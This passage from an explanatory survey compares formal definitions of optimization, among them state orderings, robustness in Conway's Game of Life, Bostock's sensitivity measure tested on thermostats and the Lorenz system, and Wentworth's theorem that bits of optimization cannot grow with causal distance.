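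Another participant argued that the one-step program fits the definition because its output register can start with any number and always ends with the right one, so the basin is large and the target set is a single number. The critic replied that this is true of any deterministic program that produces an output.

### Climbing an ordering

Altair defines optimization relative to an ordering of a dynamical system's states, which somebody has to supply. The system is optimizing if its trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through, moves up that ordering. This definition needs no target set or basin, so it covers the traveller who always wants to go faster, whose states we can rank by speed. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* notes that such a definition needs only two orderings, one for states and one for time, but that comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize takes something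 more, such as probabilities.

Altair's draft *Introduction to optimization* applies this to a cloud-covered planet. Space probes that land there roll into craters, so they move up an ordering that ranks lower positions higher. A rocket then carries samples back to Earth. Its ordering ranks all states with the samples safely on Earth above all others, which rank roughly equally. A state doesn't rank higher just because it is likely to lead to a better one, so samples on board the rocket rank no higher than samples destroyed in an explosion. A successful flight therefore shows almost no progress until it lands. Under Flint's definition, the flight could count as optimization earlier, because that definition also depends on how the rocket would respond if something pushed it off course.

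Flint's worry about preferences also applies here. Given any trajectory that never repeats a state, we can rank each state above the one before it and call the system a strong optimizer. (If the system returns to an earlier state, as an ideal satellite does after each orbit, no ordering can rank every state above the one before it.) Dovetail's *Defining optimization* doesn't treat this as a serious threat but says a good definition has to clarify it.

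Altair regards the problem as solved. His draft *Detecting optimization* compares two hypotheses, that a state arose at random and that some mechanism was steering towards it. Like Yudkowsky's argument about description length, this comparison leads to the conclusion that a mechanism aimed at exactly one random-looking sequence of coin flips is so improbable beforehand that it explains the sequence no better than chance does. But if 30 flips all land heads, a mechanism that always produces heads is about a thousand times as probable as luck, even if we gave it only a one-in-a-million chance beforehand.

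This is a reasonable way to rule out orderings invented afterwards, but it depends on which targets seemed plausible beforehand. A commenter on Flint's essay makes a similar point about his target sets. Whether we say a system is optimizing depends largely on whether its final states seem to us to form a natural group, and this depends on what we have seen before.

### A fully specified example

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) tests Flint's ideas in Conway's Game of Life, which has exact rules that do not separate an agent from its environment. The game takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

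Krakovna and Kumar call any state of the whole grid a pattern. They represent a possible agent by a pattern p with finitely many live cells, and its surroundings by another pattern c, the context. To combine them, they copy p onto c, together with a border one cell wide. The result, c(p), is an ordinary starting state with only one possible future. If P is a set of target patterns and C a set of contexts, then

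p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C, the grid that starts as c(p) eventually reaches a pattern in P.

The basin of attraction is the largest set C for which this is true. In Flint's cases someone interferes while the system is running, but here every disturbance is present at the start. For example, the context can contain a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, on course to hit p after a hundred steps.

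Their main example of an optimizing system is the eater, a small pattern that destroys a glider and then recovers its own shape. The contexts are grids with a glider heading towards the eater, and the target is a grid with only the eater on it. They compare this to a ball settling in a valley. A commenter pointed out that the glider has to approach along a particular diagonal. Another pattern, Eater 2, can destroy gliders in four neighbouring lanes.

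Even in the Game of Life, it is hard to say what counts as an optimizing system. Krakovna and Kumar at first included the empty grid, because a few scattered live cells added to it die out. They withdrew the example because any finite pattern can survive scattered cells that die out far away from it, so every finite pattern would qualify. They also say that the block, a square of four live cells, is not an optimizing system, like the bottle cap. Yet a block recovers if one of its cells is killed, since that cell has three live neighbours and comes back at the next step, but a live cell placed right next to the block can destroy it.

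The block is therefore robust in some contexts but not in many. Krakovna and Kumar think a system looks more like an optimizing system when C is larger and P is smaller. They consider measuring these sizes by counting patterns, counting live cells or using Kolmogorov complexity, but don't settle on a method. So the exact rules of the Game of Life determine what happens after a disturbance, but not how small a target must be.

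Their definition of retargetability also requires a measure of size, because a small change to the pattern must be enough to give it a new target. For example, rotating a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, makes it fire into a different quarter of the grid. Similarly, changing the input to a pattern that works as a general-purpose computer changes its result. But a context that alters the input also changes the result, so the same feature makes the computer easy to retarget and less robust. Krakovna and Kumar suggest there may be a general trade-off between retargetability and robustness, but they don't prove one.

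## Finding the part of a causal network that is optimizing

Flint thinks the question "is this part an optimizer?" often has no answer. In a series of forum posts in 2022 and a summary in 2023, J Bostock tried to answer it for any region of a causal network. A region is any set of variables, such as a thermostat's settings at different times.

Bostock wanted to do this without several things that other measures rely on. One is the null action, which means doing nothing. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* suggests measuring agents against one that always takes this action. But it is often unclear what counts as doing nothing, and different choices of null action give different scores, as they did for the idle game player.

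Bostock also wanted to avoid relying on repeated trials, because something that acts only once can still be an optimizer, or on uncertainty, because there should be optimizers even in a universe without chance. Absolute time was the hardest thing to avoid. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment, so "the state of the universe at time t" has no single meaning. A causal network avoids this problem because it needs only the order of causes and effects.

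### Breaking the link between a thermostat and its room

Bostock's first attempt avoids null actions and repeated trials but still uses probabilities and time steps. A room is hot, warm or cold, and its thermostat is on high, low or off. In each step, the room gets one level warmer if the thermostat is on high, stays the same if it is on low and gets one level cooler if it is off, but never goes above hot or below cold. In the same step, the thermostat's next setting depends on the current temperature, and is high if the room is cold, low if it is warm and off if it is hot.

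Suppose three combinations of room temperature and thermostat setting are equally likely: cold and high, warm and low, hot and off. After one step the room is warm in every case, and only the thermostat's setting is uncertain, so the entropy is 1.58 bits. If each temperature and setting is as likely as before but the two are independent, all nine starting combinations are possible, and the entropy after one step is 2.73 bits. Bostock counts the difference, 1.14 bits, as the optimization.

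This comparison replaces the null action with a shuffled one. The thermostat uses each setting as often as before, but regardless of the temperature, so nobody has to decide what would happen if the thermostat did nothing.

A "smart" thermostat switches to low when it is about to make the room warm. From the same three combinations, it always ends up on low in a warm room, so the entropy falls to zero. The entropy is 2.20 bits in the shuffled case, so the smart thermostat scores 2.20 bits, almost twice the plain one's score.

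Both scores depend on a starting distribution that matches each temperature with the right setting. In the second post, Bostock instead makes all nine combinations equally likely and lets the system run for one step, so that any correlation comes from the thermostat's own behaviour. The shuffled comparison then covers the next step, and the plain thermostat scores zero. It reacts too late, so unless the room starts warm with the thermostat on low, the system cycles through six states in which the room keeps getting too hot and then too cold.

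For the smart thermostat, the entropies after the next step are 1.0 bits normally and 2.1 bits in the shuffled case. But shuffling itself raises the entropy from 2.2 bits to 3.0 before the thermostat has done anything. Bostock therefore subtracts this initial difference of 0.8 bits from the final difference of 1.1, which leaves about 0.3 bits.

The initial difference is the mutual information between the thermostat and the room, meaning how many bits the setting reveals about the temperature. The adjusted score is positive only if the thermostat reduces entropy by more than the information it started with. Applying the same adjustment to the matched start gives:

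| Start | Thermostat | Initial difference | Final difference | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Plain | 1.58 | 1.14 | −0.44 |
| Matched | Smart | 1.58 | 2.20 | 0.61 |
| One step after all nine are equally likely | Plain | 0.44 | 0 | −0.44 |
| One step after all nine are equally likely | Smart | 0.82 | 1.11 | 0.28 |

The plain thermostat's original 1.14 bits were therefore less than the information that the matched start had given it.

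To remove all uncertainty, Bostock tried increasingly narrow starting distributions around a single state. The adjusted score approached half of the starting entropy, so it fell toward zero as the distribution narrowed. A thermostat with continuous temperatures was harder to score, because the entropy of a continuous variable depends on the coordinates and can be negative. A version of the adjusted score based on variance always gave zero. This is expected if variance stands for the area that the distribution covers, because the thermostat's linear rule multiplies every such area by the same factor, whether or not temperature and setting are correlated.

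### Replaying the region's original behaviour

In the third post, Bostock stopped using probabilities and compared single histories. The resulting sensitivity measure needs an early variable that doesn't depend on any others, a later variable, and a region that may be optimizing the later one. The later variable has a value in each of three cases:

- w is its value in the original history.
- x is its value if someone slightly changes the early variable and everything responds.
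- y is its value after the same change if every variable in the region keeps its original value.

The score is

Op = −log₂ |(x − w) / (y − w)|,

in the limit of a very small change. If the region's response halves the effect of the change, it scores one bit. If the response doubles the effect, the score is minus one bit.

Suppose an archer shoots a single arrow after looking at a flag to judge the wind. If the wind were slightly stronger and the archer aimed as before, the arrow would land 10 mm further to the right. If the archer saw the change in the flag and corrected for it, the arrow would land only 1 mm further. The correction reduces the wind's effect to a tenth, which counts as 3.3 bits of optimization. This calculation uses one shot and no probabilities, so even an observer who knows everything would calculate a finite score.

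In the online game, keeping the region's original values would mean replaying a player's recorded key presses in a game that starts slightly differently. A player who follows a fixed plan would press the same keys anyway, so they score zero bits instead of the 36 million they got when the reference was random input.

Bostock points out that a region that doesn't depend on the early variable always scores zero, so the ability to optimize is tied to the ability to gather information. A heater that always runs at the same power and makes the room 3 degrees warmer scores zero under this measure, though it scored 6.5 bits of relative entropy in the earlier example. A thermostat that halves every deviation scores one bit and a faulty one that doubles every deviation scores minus one, whereas relative entropy gave the faulty thermostat the higher score.

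The measure also avoids the problem with the cubes, where the number of bits depended on whether someone described them by side length or volume. For tiny changes, switching from length to volume multiplies x − w and y − w by the same number, and that number cancels. The same is true of any other smooth change of scale.

### A thermostat that removes part of the error

Let R be the temperature of a room, d the target temperature and k the fraction of the error that a thermostat removes at each step:

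new R = R − k(R − d).

If we raise the starting temperature by a small amount δ, the thermostat also removes a fraction k of this extra δ at each step. The gap between the changed history and the original is therefore (1 − k)δ after one step and (1 − k)ᵗδ after t steps. If the thermostat repeats its original heating and cooling instead, it adds the same amounts in both histories, so the gap remains δ. The score is therefore

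Op = −log₂ (1 − k)ᵗ = −t log₂(1 − k).

With k = 0.01, the thermostat scores 14.5 bits over 1,000 steps. With k = 0.02, it scores 29.1 bits, almost exactly twice as much, because the score is proportional to −ln(1 − k). This equals k + k²/2 + k³/3 + …, and when k is small, every term after the first is negligible. The later terms matter for larger k, so raising k from 0.25 to 0.5 multiplies the score by 2.4. A thermostat with k = 1 removes the whole error in one step, so its score is infinite.

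Bostock simulated a thermostat whose reading is one step old, starting at 35 degrees with a target of 25. The delay raised the two scores slightly, to 14.6 and 29.7 bits, but doubling k still roughly doubled the score. Adding a large sine wave to the room's temperature made no difference, because the wave is the same in every history and cancels when we subtract.

The delay matters more when k is large. If k = 0.5, the gap is δ after one step, δ/2 after two, zero after three and −δ/4 after four, because the thermostat overshoots. The score is infinite after three steps but two bits after four. It therefore depends on the time of measurement, as the ranking measure does.

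Apart from such crossings, a thermostat would score infinity only if it brought the room to exactly the same temperature whatever had happened before. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that biologists, engineers and people who study causation tend to describe control as keeping variables constant, although typical feedback mechanisms don't do this. A thermostat can respond only to an existing deviation, and its score depends on how much of that deviation remains when the temperature is measured.

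### Limited heating power

In the simple model, heating and cooling grow in proportion to the error without limit. Bostock's fourth post uses a more realistic thermostat that changes the temperature by at most p degrees per unit of time. The thermostat runs at full power unless the room is within θ degrees of the target, where its power is proportional to the error.

While two slightly different rooms are both far from the target, they warm or cool at the same rate, so the gap between them doesn't change and the score is zero. The gap starts to shrink only when they get within θ degrees of the target. If the target is 25 degrees and p and θ are both 1, after ten units of time only rooms that started between about 14 and 36 degrees have a positive score. Rooms that started within a degree of the target have the highest scores.

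Bostock described the thermostat with a single number by integrating one minus the ratio (x − w)/(y − w) over starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees, which gave 19.96. Halving θ lowered the integral only to 19.61, while halving p lowered it to 9.98. The integral therefore depends on the thermostat's power and hardly at all on how it behaves near the target.

This is because the integral measures how much the range of temperatures shrinks. With the original heating and cooling, a room that starts one degree warmer ends one degree warmer, so the ratio is the change in final temperature per degree of starting temperature. Integrating one minus this ratio gives the starting range minus the final range. After ten units of time, a room that started at 45 degrees has cooled to 35 and one that started at 5 has warmed to 15, so the range has shrunk from 40 degrees to 20 and the integral is 20.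 In general, the integral is 2pt, where t is the time. The simulated values are slightly lower, probably because the simulation moves in small steps.

This number is in degrees, not bits, and it gives the thermostat's strength only if the range of starting temperatures is wide enough. If all the rooms start between 20 and 30 degrees, they end up close to 25, so the integral can't exceed 10 however powerful the heater is.

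The measure has a more serious problem with thermostats that only switch on and off. Suppose a thermostat checks the room every minute and either heats or cools at full power. A small enough change in the starting temperature doesn't alter any of its decisions, so the gap between the original and changed temperatures never shrinks, and the score is zero for almost every starting temperature. Yet the thermostat brings the room close to 25 degrees. Integrating over starting temperatures doesn't help, because the range shrinks only through sudden jumps at the temperatures where a decision changes, and the ratio misses these jumps.

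### The Lorenz system

Bostock also tested the measure on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of a fluid that circulates when heat drives it. MIT OpenCourseWare gives its equations in a form equivalent to

dX/dt = P(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ.

X is the speed of the flow, Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z measures how far the fluid is from a state in which heat moves through it only by conduction. Bostock set P to 10 and b to 8/3, took all the values of X as the region, and slightly changed the starting value of Y.

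With r = 0.8, the flow dies out and all three variables approach zero. This makes the fluid an optimizing system in Flint's sense, with the resting state as its target, but X gets a negative score for its effect on both Y and Z.

To see why, suppose X keeps its original values, and let u and v be the gaps in Y and Z between the changed history and the original. The equations for Y and Z then give

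du/dt = −u − Xv and dv/dt = Xu − bv.

Multiplying the first equation by u and the second by v, then adding them, cancels the terms that contain X:

½ d(u² + v²)/dt = −u² − bv².

Because b is greater than 1, the combined gap, √(u² + v²), shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t), whatever course X takes. But if X can respond, a higher Y speeds up the flow, and the faster flow raises Y through the term rX. Near the resting state, the gap in Y shrinks only as e^(−0.185t) when X responds, compared with e^(−t) when it doesn't. X's score for Y therefore falls by about 1.2 bits per unit of time, even though every gap shrinks toward zero.

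Bostock considers this result important because it shows that variables can all converge without optimizing one another. The negative score seems right, since Y would recover from the change sooner if X didn't respond to it.

When Bostock changed the starting value of Z instead, x − w and y − w had opposite signs for a short time. Their ratio was negative, so its logarithm was a complex number. Taking the absolute value of the ratio, as in the formula above, gives a real logarithm but hides the change of sign. The delayed thermostat with k = 0.5 has the same problem after four steps, when a room that started slightly warmer is slightly cooler than it would have been otherwise.

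With r = 28 the system is chaotic, so tiny gaps grow until the histories no longer resemble each other. The scores fluctuated wildly and tended to become negative. The calculation above also applies under chaos and explains this trend. If X keeps its original values, the gaps in Y and Z still shrink at least as fast as e^(−t), but if X responds, they grow on average. The score must therefore fall by more than 1.44 bits per unit of time on average.

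Bostock then limited the region to the first ten units of time, so that X could respond freely afterwards in both cases. The gaps now grew at similar average rates, so the score no longer kept falling.

Reducing the initial change from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ gave mostly the same results, which suggests that the measure is well defined even in chaotic systems. Calculus supports this, because the final state depends smoothly on the starting state over any fixed time. However, longer simulations need smaller initial changes.

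### Choosing the region

The sensitivity measure scores a region we have already chosen. To find the part of a network that is optimizing, we would have to compare many regions, and a network of only 30 variables has more than a billion. A high score also doesn't show that the region has the right boundary. If we add a wall clock to the thermostat's region, the score stays the same, because the clock doesn't affect the temperature.

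Some regions score minus infinity only because they pass a signal on. Suppose a wire connects a dial to a lamp, and turning the dial slightly makes the lamp brighter. If we choose the wire as the region and hold its current at the original value, turning the dial no longer affects the lamp. The ratio's denominator is then zero, so the wire appears to amplify the change infinitely.

The score also depends on the history, because it reflects only tiny changes to one course of events. Behaviour at 310 kelvin therefore does not affect a score at 315. On a calm day, a thermostat whose fuse blows whenever the room is half a degree off target can score as high as one that would recover from an open window in winter. Flint's definition distinguishes these thermostats by the size of their basins of attraction.

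The score also depends on the choice of early variable. A thermostat can score highly for changes in the room's starting temperature but zero for changes in its humidity.

### Stability without a goal

A leaky wall can get the same score as a thermostat. Suppose that at each step a room loses 1% of its temperature difference from the outside air, while a thermostat removes 1% of the difference from its target. The gap between two slightly different histories shrinks by 2% per step. If either the thermostat or the heat flow through the walls repeats its original behaviour, the gap shrinks by only 1%. Over 1,000 steps, the thermostat and the walls therefore each score

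1,000 × log₂(0.99/0.98) ≈ 14.6 bits.

On a cold day, the walls pull the room towards the outside temperature while the thermostat pulls it towards the target. But both reduce the effect of a change in the starting temperature, and the measure doesn't depend on where the room ends up or whether anybody wants it there.

Bostock suggests that the score along one variable looks like the second derivative of a utility function, at least among histories where the region has roughly the same power and knowledge. Even if this is right, the second derivative doesn't determine the goal. For example, the utility functions −(R − 25)² and −(R − 25)² + 10R have the same second derivative, but the best temperature is 25 degrees for one and 30 for the other.

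Power and knowledge are also hard to separate. If a thermometer registers only half of every change but the heater responds twice as strongly, k is the same as with an accurate thermometer and the original heater. Bostock argues that knowledge and values can't be separated exactly either, so a mathematical measure of an agent's behaviour has to treat them together.

Bostock also says in the summary that histories with high scores tend to be good for the region that is optimizing. This fits the thermostat with limited power, which scores highest when the room starts near its target. But the thermostat that always removes a fixed fraction of the error gets the same score whether the room starts at 25 degrees or 100.

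Bostock has uses in AI safety in mind for the measure. Developers could write the formula directly into a system instead of approximating it with machine learning, and could apply it to the activations of a neural network, which form a causal network. Bostock hopes that if high scores are good for whoever is optimizing, the measure might help specify what is good for humans. But someone who bails out a leaking boat all day, working faster whenever the water rises, would also get a high score for keeping the water level steady.

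## Why bits of optimization cannot grow with distance

In *Optimization at a Distance*, Wentworth (2022) proposes that the interesting optimizers are those that steer variables far from themselves. He measures distance by the number of layers between two parts of a causal network. For a host planning a party, the layers could be snapshots of the whole world at each moment between the planning and the party.

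The proposal is meant to solve three problems with a common picture of agents, which divides a causal network into an agent and its environment. Arrows leaving the agent are its actions, arrows entering it are its observations, and the actions optimize something.

The first problem is that this picture describes a rock as well as it describes a person. We can cut the network around a rock, call everything it does an action, and claim that it wants to do whatever it does. The picture also counts too many things as actions. A person's hair constantly bumps into air molecules, and every collision is an arrow across the body's boundary. Finally, it is unclear where the boundary belongs. Drivers often identify with the car, and people who lose a limb stop identifying with it.

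If the thing being optimized must be many layers away, a rock no longer counts as an optimizer just by behaving as it does. A commenter makes a similar point about a messy room, which a person sometimes leaves cleaner but a rock in the corner leaves much the same.

For the other two problems, Wentworth relies on an earlier result, *The Telephone Theorem*, which he takes to mean that distant things interact only through a summary, usually a small one, of the information that survives all the layers between them. Collisions between hair and air affect distant things only through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. He therefore counts only the contents of the summary as actions and observations. The same summary passes through every layer, so from far enough away it hardly matters which layer we choose as the boundary, for example whether we count a driver's car as part of the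 agent.

### Whether distance excludes anything

Wentworth had himself raised an objection when Adam Shimi first suggested to him that distant optimization might be important. Dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from a goal, can turn any goal about a distant variable into a goal about actions. Suppose a party succeeds with probability 0.8 if the host sends invitations and 0.1 otherwise, and that success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. We can then give sending invitations a utility of 0.8 and not sending them a utility of 0.1. A host who cares only about these new utilities will act just like one who cares only about the party. In general, if X is the distant variable and u its utility function, the utility of an action A is

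u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)],

where do(A) means that someone sets the action to A.

So all distant optimization is also nearby optimization. Wentworth replied that the reverse need not be true. Suppose there are eight buttons, and four open the left door while the other four open the right one. If a person prefers one of the left door's buttons to another, that preference can't come from a goal about which door opens. Shimi recalled an intuition that there are more ways to optimize something nearby than a particular distant thing. In this example, ignoring ties, there are 40,320 ways to rank the buttons but only two ways to rank the doors.

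Wentworth says he hasn't yet shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't. Distance alone isn't enough, because a rock lying on one of the buttons keeps a door open just as well as a person would. Another commenter imagines a human who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock, and asks whether the optimizer is the human, the rock or both. Wentworth answers that he is only offering necessary conditions. One thing he leaves out is robustness to changes in the environment, and he thinks a rock doesn't look like an optimizer because it lacks this. Flint's definition includes robustness. If somebody rewires the buttons, a person who wants the left door open will move to another button, while the rock will stay where it is.

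Bacteria seem to be a counterexample, because they swim towards food by following chemicals right next to them. Wentworth replies that things which persist, such as bacteria and humans, optimize their own future state, which is far away in time. Rocks also persist, and Wentworth accepts that one could say a rock optimizes itself, but he doesn't find this kind of optimization interesting. Robustness again seems to distinguish the two, since a bacterium can repair some damage to itself and a rock can't.

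One commenter asked about an agent that cares only about things close to it, and suggested that such an agent would usually have to influence distant things anyway, as a means to its nearby goals. Wentworth says that if an agent doesn't care about distant things even as a means, he probably doesn't care about the agent, because it will stay in its corner of the universe. His requirement therefore identifies the optimizers that matter to everyone else, but it doesn't show that other agents aren't optimizing.

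### The theorem and its proof

Wentworth compares distant optimization to a phased array, a set of small antennas whose waves combine into one strong beam. His theorem about relative entropy limits how many bits of optimization can arrive at a distance.

Let M₀ be the optimizer's direct outputs, and let M₁, M₂ and so on be the layers after them. Each layer has an actual distribution P and a reference distribution Q. The theorem assumes that the optimizer is the only part of the network that differs between the two cases. Once we know the value of one layer, the probabilities for the next layer are therefore the same with the optimizer as without it:

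P(Mᵢ₊₁ given Mᵢ) = Q(Mᵢ₊₁ given Mᵢ).

Write D(Mᵢ) for the relative entropy between the actual and reference distributions of layer i. The theorem states that

D(Mᵢ₊₁) ≤ D(Mᵢ).

The bits of optimization can stay the same or fall at each step, but they can't rise, so the bits at a distant target can't exceed those in the optimizer's outputs.

The proof uses the chain rule for relative entropy. The probability of a pair of values is the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given the first. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the relative entropy of two layers together is the relative entropy of one layer plus whatever remains in the other once we know the first. We can start with either layer. Starting with the earlier one gives

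D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ) + D(Mᵢ₊₁ given Mᵢ).

The last term is zero, because the assumption makes the two conditional distributions identical. Starting with the later layer gives

D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ given Mᵢ₊₁).

Both right-hand sides equal the same quantity, so

D(Mᵢ) − D(Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ given Mᵢ₊₁).

Relative entropy is never negative, which proves the theorem. The equation also gives the exact loss at each step. Written out, it is

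D(Mᵢ given Mᵢ₊₁) = Σ P(y) D(P(Mᵢ given y) || Q(Mᵢ given y)),

where the sum runs over the values y of the later layer. For each of these values, we compare what the earlier layer was probably doing with the optimizer and without it, then average over the values that actually occur.

Relative entropy is the average evidence that a layer gives for the optimizer's presence. The step from an earlier layer to a later one works the same way with or without the optimizer, so someone who has seen the earlier layer learns nothing more about the optimizer's presence from the later one. Someone who has seen only the later layer may still learn more from the earlier one, and the loss is the average amount they would learn.

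In the faulty wire example from the first section, holding the button down was one bit of optimization at the button and 0.19 bits at the lamp. With the button held down, the lamp is on three quarters of the time. When it is on, the reference probability that the button is down is 3/4, so the button adds log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits. When the lamp is off, that probability is 1/4, so the button adds two bits. The average is 0.81 bits, which is the difference between 1 and 0.19.

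### Eight buttons, four lamps and two doors

Bits can also disappear when nothing is faulty. Suppose there are eight buttons and, without the optimizer, somebody presses one at random. Buttons 1 and 2 light lamp A, buttons 3 and 4 light lamp B, and so on up to lamp D. Lamps A and B open the left door, and lamps C and D open the right one.

An optimizer that always presses button 1 raises the probability of that press from 1/8 to 1, which is three bits. The probability of lamp A rises from 1/4 to 1, which is two bits, and the probability that the left door opens rises from 1/2 to 1, which is one bit. The loss formula gives the same result. If lamp A is lit, the reference probability that somebody pressed button 1 is 1/2, and the actual probability is 1. The loss from button to lamp is therefore the one bit that remains in the button once we know the lamp. The same calculation gives another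 one-bit loss between the lamps and the doors.

The losses depend on how the optimizer chooses its buttons:

| Buttons used, with equal probability | Bits at the buttons | Bits at the lamps | Bits at the doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An optimizer whose only goal is to open the left door can press any of the first four buttons at random. It applies one bit of optimization at the buttons, and none of it is lost. If it always presses button 1, it applies two more bits that make no difference to the door. An optimizer that presses only odd-numbered buttons applies one bit at the buttons and none anywhere else, because every lamp is as likely to light as before.

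The number of bits at an optimizer's outputs is therefore an upper limit on the number at the target. The number at the target may be lower, because the optimizer may use its bits on distinctions that don't affect the target. To guarantee an outcome with reference probability q, the optimizer needs at least log₂(1/q) bits at the target, and so at least that many at its outputs.

### An hour in an online game

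A commenter checked their understanding of the theorem with the online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second. An hour of play carries at most 36 million bits, measured relative to random play. The player wants to make something absurd happen in that hour, such as every character falling over dead at the same moment. By the theorem, the player can't guarantee any event whose probability under random play is below 2^(−36,000,000). Wentworth confirmed this intuition.

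A simpler argument gives the same limit. If some sequence of inputs guarantees the event, random play will produce that sequence with probability 2^(−36,000,000), so the event is at least that likely under random play. The forum user tgbrooks found the limit trivial for this reason, and pointed out that an idle player would be a more natural reference.

The simpler argument also gives a much stronger limit when the player may fail. If a plan works with probability p, the event must have a probability of at least p × 2^(−36,000,000) under random play. If an event is ten bits rarer than the limit, with a probability of 2^(−36,000,010) under random play, the player has at most one chance in 1,024 of causing it. The theorem would allow a success rate of 99.9999%, though not 100%, because relative entropy is an average, and with an event this rare, even a one-in-a-million chance of failure lowers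 it by 36 bits.

The stronger limit comes from the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x) instead of the average of its logarithm. This ratio can't grow from layer to layer either, because each probability in the next layer is a weighted sum of probabilities in the current one, with the same weights for P and Q. If no actual probability in the current layer is more than c times its reference probability, the same is true in the next.

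### An old result in information theory

Wentworth's theorem is a form of the data-processing inequality, which states that passing two distributions through the same process can't increase their relative entropy. A more familiar form of the inequality concerns mutual information. If X affects Z only through Y, then Z can't contain more information about X than Y does. For example, editing a blurred photograph can make it look sharper, but can't recover details of the scene that the photograph doesn't contain.

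To connect the two forms, let X indicate whether the optimizer is present, let Y be its outputs and let Z be a distant layer. The distant layer can't contain more information about the optimizer's presence than the outputs do. The result also holds for the other f-divergences, the family of measures that includes relative entropy. Alfréd Rényi, who introduced the family, proved that they all decrease in Markov processes.

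The critic who gave the example of the shifting bell curve recognized the theorem as an information-theoretic version of the second law of thermodynamics, which Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas discuss in their textbook *Elements of Information Theory*. Wentworth had assumed that someone had already proved it.

The second law follows if we also assume that there are N states and that each step leaves the uniform distribution unchanged. If the reference distribution starts uniform, it stays uniform, and the relative entropy at every step is log₂ N − H(P). Since the relative entropy can't rise, the entropy H(P) can't fall.

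For example, someone tilts the box of 16 slots so the marble ends up in one of the lowest four, then lays it flat again. Small random shakes move the marble between neighbouring slots without favouring any direction. The entropy of its position gradually rises from two bits to four, and the relative entropy falls from two bits to zero. The critic compares this to rooms that don't stay tidy. *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* also derives the second law from the structure of a Markov process.

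The theorem holds even in networks where entropy stays constant or falls. When the optimizer always presses button 1, it is certain which lamp will light and which door will open, so the entropy is zero at every layer while the relative entropy falls from three bits to one. If a ball is equally likely to start at any of 16 places on the sides of a valley and always rolls to the bottom, the entropy of its position falls from four bits to zero. A person who chooses the starting place applies four bits of optimization at the start and none at the end, because the ball would have reached the bottom anyway.

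A commenter who confused these two quantities raised another objection to the theorem. In one of their examples, a program removes junk from a file, which lets a compression program shrink the file more effectively. The first program seems to have more effect later than it had immediately. tgbrooks replied that relative entropy doesn't measure file size. Suppose the file normally contains a random English word, and the first program replaces it with "0". The compressed file is only a few bytes shorter, but the relative entropy is infinite because "0" never appears in the reference case.

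The commenter then restated the idea with numbered states. A simple version has 128 equally likely states, and the optimizer halves each state's number, rounding up. A later process divides numbers up to 64 by four and larger numbers by two, again rounding up.

| | Before the later process | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy without the optimizer | 7 | 5.5 |
| Entropy with the optimizer | 6 | 4 |
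| Difference in entropy | 1 | 1.5 |
| Relative entropy | 1 | 1 |

The difference in entropy grows with distance, as the commenter expected, but the relative entropy stays at one bit. This is because the optimizer has only ensured that the final number is between 1 and 16, which already had a probability of 1/2. Wentworth replied to a related question that the theorem measures only what the optimizer contributes, not optimization by other parts of the environment.

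### What makes one layer follow another

The critic also found a problem with the proof's diagram, in which some arrows ran from later layers back to earlier ones. In the simplest such case, the arrows run from M₀ to M₂ and from M₂ to M₁. The theorem requires the probabilities of M₂ given M₁ to be the same with and without the optimizer. But by Bayes' rule, these depend on the prior probabilities of M₂, which the optimizer changes.

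The critic gave no numbers, but we can calculate them for the button example. Let M₀ be the buttons, M₁ the doors and M₂ the lamps, and suppose that the optimizer always presses button 1. If the left door is open, the probability that lamp A is lit is 1/2 in the reference case and 1 in the actual case. The relative entropy is three bits at M₀, one at M₁ and two at M₂, so it rises from M₁ to M₂.

Wentworth replied that the direction of the arrows shouldn't matter. In a chain, we can reverse all the arrows and still describe the same probabilities. He thought the layers could be treated as a sequence of nested Markov blankets, which would form a chain whichever way the individual arrows pointed. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a network from the rest. *The Telephone Theorem* gives the example of a box that somebody closes and later opens. The inside can interact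 with the outside only through the walls or through the state of the box when it closes or opens. In a nested sequence, each blanket separates all the earlier ones from the rest of the network, as successive layers of air do around a toaster.

Each layer screens off the next one from the optimizer's outputs, meaning that once we know the current layer, knowing the outputs doesn't help us predict the next. The optimizer changes how often each output occurs, but it can't change the probabilities of the next layer given both the outputs and the current layer. Because of the screening off, those probabilities depend only on the current layer, so given that layer they are the same with and without optimization, as the theorem assumes.

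The critic's chain lacks this property. Someone who knows the left door is open can still learn from the buttons whether lamp A or lamp B is lit, so the doors don't screen off the lamps from the buttons. The example refutes the claim that we can number the layers in any order, but not the theorem for nested blankets.

Wentworth's remark about reversing arrows isn't enough on its own. The arrows can be reversed in both the actual case and the reference case, but the reversed rules differ between the two. For instance, if lamp A is lit, the probability that button 1 was pressed is 1/2 in one case and 1 in the other. The sequence of layers therefore has to begin with the optimizer's outputs. We also have to test for screening off with outputs that vary, as they do in the reference case. If the optimizer always presses button 1, knowing which button was pressed adds no information, so every variable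 passes the test.

The critic suggested requiring every variable in a layer to come after all the variables in the previous one. This excludes the relabelled lamps and doors but isn't sufficient. Suppose a camera records which door opens, and a separate cable sends the camera the number of the button. The recording comes after the door and has three bits, while the door has one. The door forms a layer only together with the cable.

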